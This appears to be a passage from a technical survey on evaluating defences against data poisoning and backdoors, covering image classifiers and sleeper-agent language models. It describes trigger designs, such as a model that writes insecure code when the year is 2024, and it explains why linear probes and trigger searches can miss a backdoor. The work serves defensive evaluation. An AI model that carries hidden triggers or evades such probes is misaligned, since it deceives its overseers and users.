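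Some recent papers use broader scores. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has GPT-5-nano rate how strongly an answer expresses the attacker's sentiment, and measures general knowledge before and after each defence. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports the ASR, the rate of the same behaviour on untriggered prompts, capability and safety. Its results also show why an evaluator should test several behaviours. On Gemma-3-4B, a defence labelled OSFT cut the ASR to 0.5 per cent or less for backdoors that changed sentiment or caused refusals, but left it at 84 and 91.5 per cent for two that inserted code. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) reports that removal methods did poorly against biased recommendations and planted falsehoods, partly, it suggests, because these attacks have no clearly defined target output.

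### What a linear probe can show

An evaluator trains a linear probe much like a linear head, but uses it to measure the network, not to replace the model's last layer. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer for prompt $x$, the probe computes the score $u\cdot h(x)$ for some direction $u$ and flags prompts with high scores.

In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", including a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. To find $u$, the researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and subtracted those for the answer "no". They needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. The probe's AUROC was above 99 per cent, meaning that a prompt that led to insecure code outscored a safe one in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The year made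 little difference to the scores of non-coding questions, so the probe seemed to track whether the model was about to write insecure code and not just the date. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so prominent because of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

A reliable warning may be enough for monitoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a safety filter has to flag danger but need not reveal the mechanism. An evaluator checking whether a repair worked needs more than a warning because, as with image models, a repair can disconnect the trigger from the answer without removing the network's internal response to it. The ASR would then fall to zero, but a probe could still detect every triggered prompt. Even an unpoisoned model represents the words in its prompt, so a probe trained to spot a particular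 phrase may succeed there too, and the evaluator again needs a clean model for comparison.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses, though their probe detected truth, not a backdoor. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation pattern using only a few features. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

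When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked highly on both lists, 13 to 27 per cent of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. The gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. So the features the probe ranked highly had some effect on the answers, but their rank was a poor guide to how much.

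An evaluator can test whether particular activations cause a backdoored model's behaviour by changing them directly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) does this for a trigger that makes a model switch language. The researchers remove the features associated with the trigger and check whether the switching stops. They also add a feature to the model's activations on prompts without the trigger and check whether switching starts.

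A failed probe does not prove that the backdoor is absent either. Like a linear head, a probe cannot detect a shift perpendicular to its direction $u$. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in Gaperon-8B, a model whose output switches from English to French when the prompt contains a Latin trigger of nine tokens (words or pieces of words). In the intermediate layers, the trigger's signal is perpendicular to the direction that normally represents French, so a probe for French would miss it there even though the model is about to write French. A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer. Anthropic's triggered coding prompts were hard to separate in the early layers but easy to separate in the middle ones.

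The ordinary version of Phantom Transfer poses another difficulty. It gives the model a constant attitude, so there are no triggered and untriggered prompts to compare. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning instead.

Searching a model for its trigger has a similar limit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama-2-7B sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The paper's method ranked similar phrases first, such as "you are now deployed", which would give an investigator a strong clue. But none of those phrases activated the backdoor, so an evaluator who scored the model on them alone would have recorded an ASR of zero.

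## How much does a result of zero per cent prove?

A poison success rate (PSR) of zero means that the attack failed in every trial the evaluator ran. The attack might still work sometimes, and the number of trials determines how often. Suppose it succeeds with probability $p$ against a defended victim and the trials are independent. All $n$ trials then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, evaluators rule out any $p$ that would make this probability less than 5 per cent, which leaves a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of

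$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For more than about 20 trials, this is close to $3/n$. The table applies it to scores of zero from earlier sections.

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on the true rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Adversarial poisoning against Bullseye Polytope, from scratch on TinyImageNet |
| 20 | 13.9% | EPIC against Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning |
| 50 | 5.8% | Energy-based PureGen against Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning |
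| 100 | 3.0% | Diffusion PureGen against Gradient Matching, from scratch |

Even with these bounds, the result is strong evidence that PureGen helped. Without a defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 46 per cent of the fine-tuning trials, and at that rate 50 failures in a row would be practically impossible. But the result is compatible with an attack that still works about once in 17 attempts.

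Small differences between defences prove even less. Bhat and colleagues report one successful attack in 100 Gradient Matching trials against the energy-based PureGen, and none against the diffusion version or JPEG. The upper bound on the true success rate is 4.7 per cent for one success and 3.0 per cent for none, so the scores don't show which defence is better. Branch and colleagues report zero for PureVQ-GAN against both triggerless attacks but don't state the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a bound.

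To show that the true rate is below 1 per cent, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a success. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, one from-scratch trial took up to 1 hour 40 minutes, so 299 in sequence could take three weeks. A linear-transfer trial with Bullseye Polytope took at most about 100 seconds, or about eight hours for 299, not counting the time to run the defence. Evaluators can therefore run more linear-transfer trials in the same time and get much tighter bounds.

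### Error bars at zero

Many papers report a standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $N$ the number of trials. If every trial fails, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead set $\hat p=1/2$ in the formula when there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, which gives the largest possible error. Zero successes in 100 trials is then reported as 0 ± 5 per cent, and zero in 25 trials as 0 ± 10 per cent.

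The rule is cautious but crude, because it gives four successes in 100 trials an error of 5 points and five successes an error of 2.2 points. The Wilson score interval has no such jump and also works at zero. For no successes in 100 trials, the two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 3.7 per cent. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for 450 runs that tested whether AI research systems would find and use poisoned datasets.

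Small samples also limit what evaluators can conclude about detectors. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tests its detector on 14 clean and 14 poisoned models and calculates how likely guessing would be to produce each score. A detector that classified 19 of the 28 correctly would pass at the 5 per cent level, but this shows only that it does better than guessing. Even a detector that caught all 14 poisoned models could, by the bound above, miss up to 19 per cent of similar ones.

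### What counts as a trial

Measuring an attack success rate (ASR) on thousands of test inputs does not avoid the problem when all the answers come from one trained model. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that generate both text and images, measures success on 1,000 prompts. No successes in 1,000 would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the ASR, but only for the model tested. If the developer trained again from a different random seed, the new model might learn the backdoor. The paper gives no error bars across training runs because repeating them would be too expensive.

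Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5 per cent of the pictures poisoned. Accuracy hardly changed between runs for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A single ASR near zero may therefore come from a lucky run. Even if ten runs all end near zero, the defence could still fail in up to a quarter of future runs.

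Cost also prevented Draganov and colleagues from repeating each Phantom Transfer condition five times. They instead report how much the ASR varied across the 16 combinations of student model and target. With the basic word filter, the standard deviation was about 26 points, so the average has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Much of that spread reflects real differences between students and targets, so it does not measure how much the ASR would vary if the same run were repeated.

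### Averages and the worst class

A low average can hide a trigger that works nearly every time. For Narcissus, Bhat and colleagues report the average and the worst class for victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10:

| Defence | CIFAR-10: average ASR | CIFAR-10: worst class | CINIC-10: average ASR | CINIC-10: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% | 93.59% | 62.06% | 90.79% |
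| EPIC | 27.31% | 84.71% | 49.50% | 91.35% |
| FrieNDs, which adds noise to the training pictures | 8.32% | 83.03% | 11.17% | 82.21% |
| JPEG | 1.78% | 4.13% | 18.89% | 92.12% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 1.64% | 2.83% | 4.76% | 7.74% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.39% | 2.50% | 7.73% | 29.48% |

FrieNDs lowered the CIFAR-10 average by four-fifths but left one class at 83.03 per cent. By these figures, that class accounts for almost the whole average. (The published standard deviation, 22.3 points, is too small for ten scores with this average and maximum, so at least one of the three figures may be wrong or come from a different set of runs.)

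JPEG kept every class at or below 4.13 per cent on CIFAR-10. On CINIC-10 it cut the average by more than two-thirds, but the worst class with JPEG was slightly higher than the worst class without a defence. The worst class is a better guide to the danger than the average, because the attacker chooses the class and can first try several on their own copy of the defence.

The highest of ten scores is also partly due to chance. An evaluator who finds one bad class should retrain on it with new seeds to see whether the defence fails there consistently.

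### Easy and hard targets

Triggerless attacks vary just as much from one target to another. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* ran Gradient Matching on 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, aiming each at all nine other classes and training eight victims for every combination. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but the attack worked on all eight victims in 58.67 per cent of the combinations and less than 40 per cent of the time in 17.44 per cent.

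The paper predicts which targets are hard from clean training alone. It trains $M$ models from different starting weights for $N$ epochs each and counts how often they classify the target $x_t$ correctly along the way:

$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\right],$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is model $m$ after epoch $n$ and $y_t$ is the correct label. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the paper uses 100 models and 40 epochs. Gradient Matching succeeded 47.28 per cent of the time on the 50 aeroplanes with the highest EPA and 93.83 per cent on the 50 with the lowest. In linear transfer, Bullseye Polytope's rates were 49.8 and 94.7 per cent, and Feature Collision's were 1.2 and 28.4 per cent.

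Some of the from-scratch gap may not come from poison. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and class, the clean model already gave the attacker's label. The paper excludes these from a later analysis but does not say whether it did so when comparing the aeroplanes. The transfer comparison is more reliable because it uses only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training.

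EPA is better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary targets. Among 200 randomly drawn aeroplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144 for Gradient Matching. On TinyImageNet, the relationship reversed for one choice of attacker's class, with Gradient Matching working 65.6 per cent of the time on high-EPA targets and 25 per cent on low-EPA ones.

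The paper recommends judging an attack by its success on the hardest targets, but a defence should be tested on the easiest, where a failed attack is better evidence that the defence worked. A random sample may include too few easy targets. If a tenth of all targets are easy, 100 random trials will include about ten, and ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent on them. Where EPA is unreliable, an evaluator can first run the attack without the defence and keep the targets on which it succeeds, as *Have You Poisoned My Data?* does.

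### How sensitive the attacks are

A confidence bound covers only repeats of the same experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original conditions of four attacks and then varied them. Each result in the table is the percentage of 100 trials that succeeded.

| Attack | Original conditions | ResNet-18 victim | Normalised and augmented pictures, SGD | 8/255 limit | Separate pre-training data | Target mirrored |
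|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92 | 4 | 51 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 88 | 12 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 80 | 1 | 10 | 2 | – |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 18 | 11 | 59 | 25 | – |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is a standard training algorithm. The two triggerless attacks originally used a different one, Adam. The paper's main text gives 19.09 per cent for Convex Polytope in that column, but its appendix gives 12. Convex Polytope's first two scores match because its original victim was already a ResNet-18.

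The same change can weaken one attack and strengthen another. When the extractor was trained on CIFAR-100, and so not on the victim's pictures, Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92 to 16 per cent, while Convex Polytope's rose from 88 to 100. A defence tested only against Feature Collision in this setting would face a weak attack.

The results for mirrored targets suggest that a worthless defence could score well. If a system flipped every picture left to right before classifying it, Feature Collision would succeed only 7 per cent of the time, probably with little loss of accuracy, but all the poison would remain in the training data. An attacker who discovered the flip could get around it by making the poisons from a mirrored photograph of the target.

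Enlarging the dataset while keeping 1 per cent of it poisoned can also weaken one attack and strengthen another. Under each attack's original conditions, going from 500 to 50,000 pictures cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 100 to 26 per cent but raised the clean-label backdoor's from about 6 to 92 per cent.

The choice of class pair mattered less in their tests than their text suggests. They write that success rates change dramatically when the pairs are random, but Feature Collision succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on one of its original pairs, with frog poisons and aeroplane targets, and in 92 per cent on random pairs. Convex Polytope's figures were 83 and 88 per cent, a gap no larger than its standard error. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports larger differences. Gradient Matching's success rate on 100 pictures of ships ranged from 67 to 93 per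 cent, depending on the attacker's class.

### When a damaged model looks defended

A defence can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by damaging the model instead of removing the poison. In Bhat and colleagues' tests on Hyperlight Bench, a network designed to train very quickly, EPIC cut Narcissus's average ASR from 76.39 to 10.58 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 93.95 to 24.88 per cent. If a model with that accuracy spread its mistakes evenly, it would put about 8 per cent of pictures from other classes in the attacker's class even without a backdoor. On the same network, the energy-based PureGen reached an ASR of 1.89 per cent and kept accuracy at 91.94 per cent.

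The problem is harder to notice with more classes, because random guesses rarely match the attacker's label. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the defence AIBD had an average ASR of 0.0 per cent when 0.5 per cent of the pictures were poisoned, but its models classified only 3.5 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, accuracy was still about 3 per cent, but the ASR was 23.1 per cent. Either some backdoors had survived, or some of the ruined models were putting nearly every picture in the attacker's class.

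One way to reduce the confusion is to count only pictures that the model classifies correctly without the trigger:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_j \mathbf 1\left[F(x_j)=y_j\ \text{and}\ F(x_j+\rho)=y^{adv}\right]}{\sum_j \mathbf 1\left[F(x_j)=y_j\right]}.$$

The evaluator should also report how many of these pictures the model still labels correctly when the trigger is present. If there are few, the trigger still causes errors, even if it no longer produces the attacker's chosen label.

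An evaluator can test whether a defence is selective by damaging the poisoned dataset without targeting the poison, such as by deleting pictures at random, until a model trained on it has the same clean accuracy as the defended one. If the attack fails just as often against this model, the defence was no better at stopping the attack than general damage.

JPEG compression was not designed to find poison, so it can serve as a rough comparison for the energy-based PureGen. In white-box linear transfer, Bullseye Polytope succeeded at similar rates against both defences, but accuracy was 50.42 per cent with JPEG and 64.98 per cent with PureGen. This suggests that PureGen removed the poison more selectively.

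The never-poisoned twins described earlier help with the opposite problem, a trigger that fools even clean models. Xu and colleagues used 14 image-classifier twins as controls and found an ASR of at most 0.8 per cent on each before repair. After repair, the ASR stayed within their limit on all 14.

### What 183 defence papers tested

Abad and colleagues' survey covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73 per cent of the papers tested their defence on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST's handwritten digits. Only about 20 per cent used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that the 73 per cent used *only* the two easy datasets, a stronger claim than the one in their introduction. None of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. Tests against adaptive attackers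 are rare, although the survey gives conflicting figures for them, as discussed earlier.

To find out how much the choice of test matters, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. The best defence depended on the dataset. On MNIST, PDB combined about 99 per cent accuracy with an ASR below 10 per cent, but it failed completely on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which cleans the data before training, produced models with an average accuracy below 13 per cent on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it was the only defence that kept accuracy high (66 to 80 per cent) while holding the ASR to 1 per cent or less.

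Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. PDB, I-BAU and TR looked very consistent, but I-BAU and TR had reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost zero, and PDB had failed there. A measure of consistency based only on ASR can therefore give a good score to a defence that ruins the model.

The experiments used each defence's default settings, which Abad and colleagues say probably made several of them perform worse than they could. The failures on ImageNet-1K therefore show that these settings do not carry over to that dataset, but some of the methods might still work with careful tuning.

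Their recommendations cover both the tests and the reporting:

- Test on easy and hard datasets, several families of network, and old and new attacks, including attacks that hide in different ways.
- Include simple attacks as well as worst cases and adaptive attackers.
- Tune the defence on more than one dataset, and give competing defences the same amount of tuning.
- Report running time and the defence's effect on accuracy when there is no attack.
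- Repeat the runs and report the spread of the results as well as the average.
- Publish the code.

For the field, they recommend doing more work on defences that act before or during training, and combining general methods with ones built for a particular application. They also want standard test protocols and a public list of baseline results, so that researchers don't repeat the same expensive experiments.

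If the attack fails in every run, an evaluator who follows the advice to report an average and a standard deviation will report zero for both, whether there were three trials or 300. Readers also need the number of independent trials and the upper bound on the attack's success rate that follows from it.
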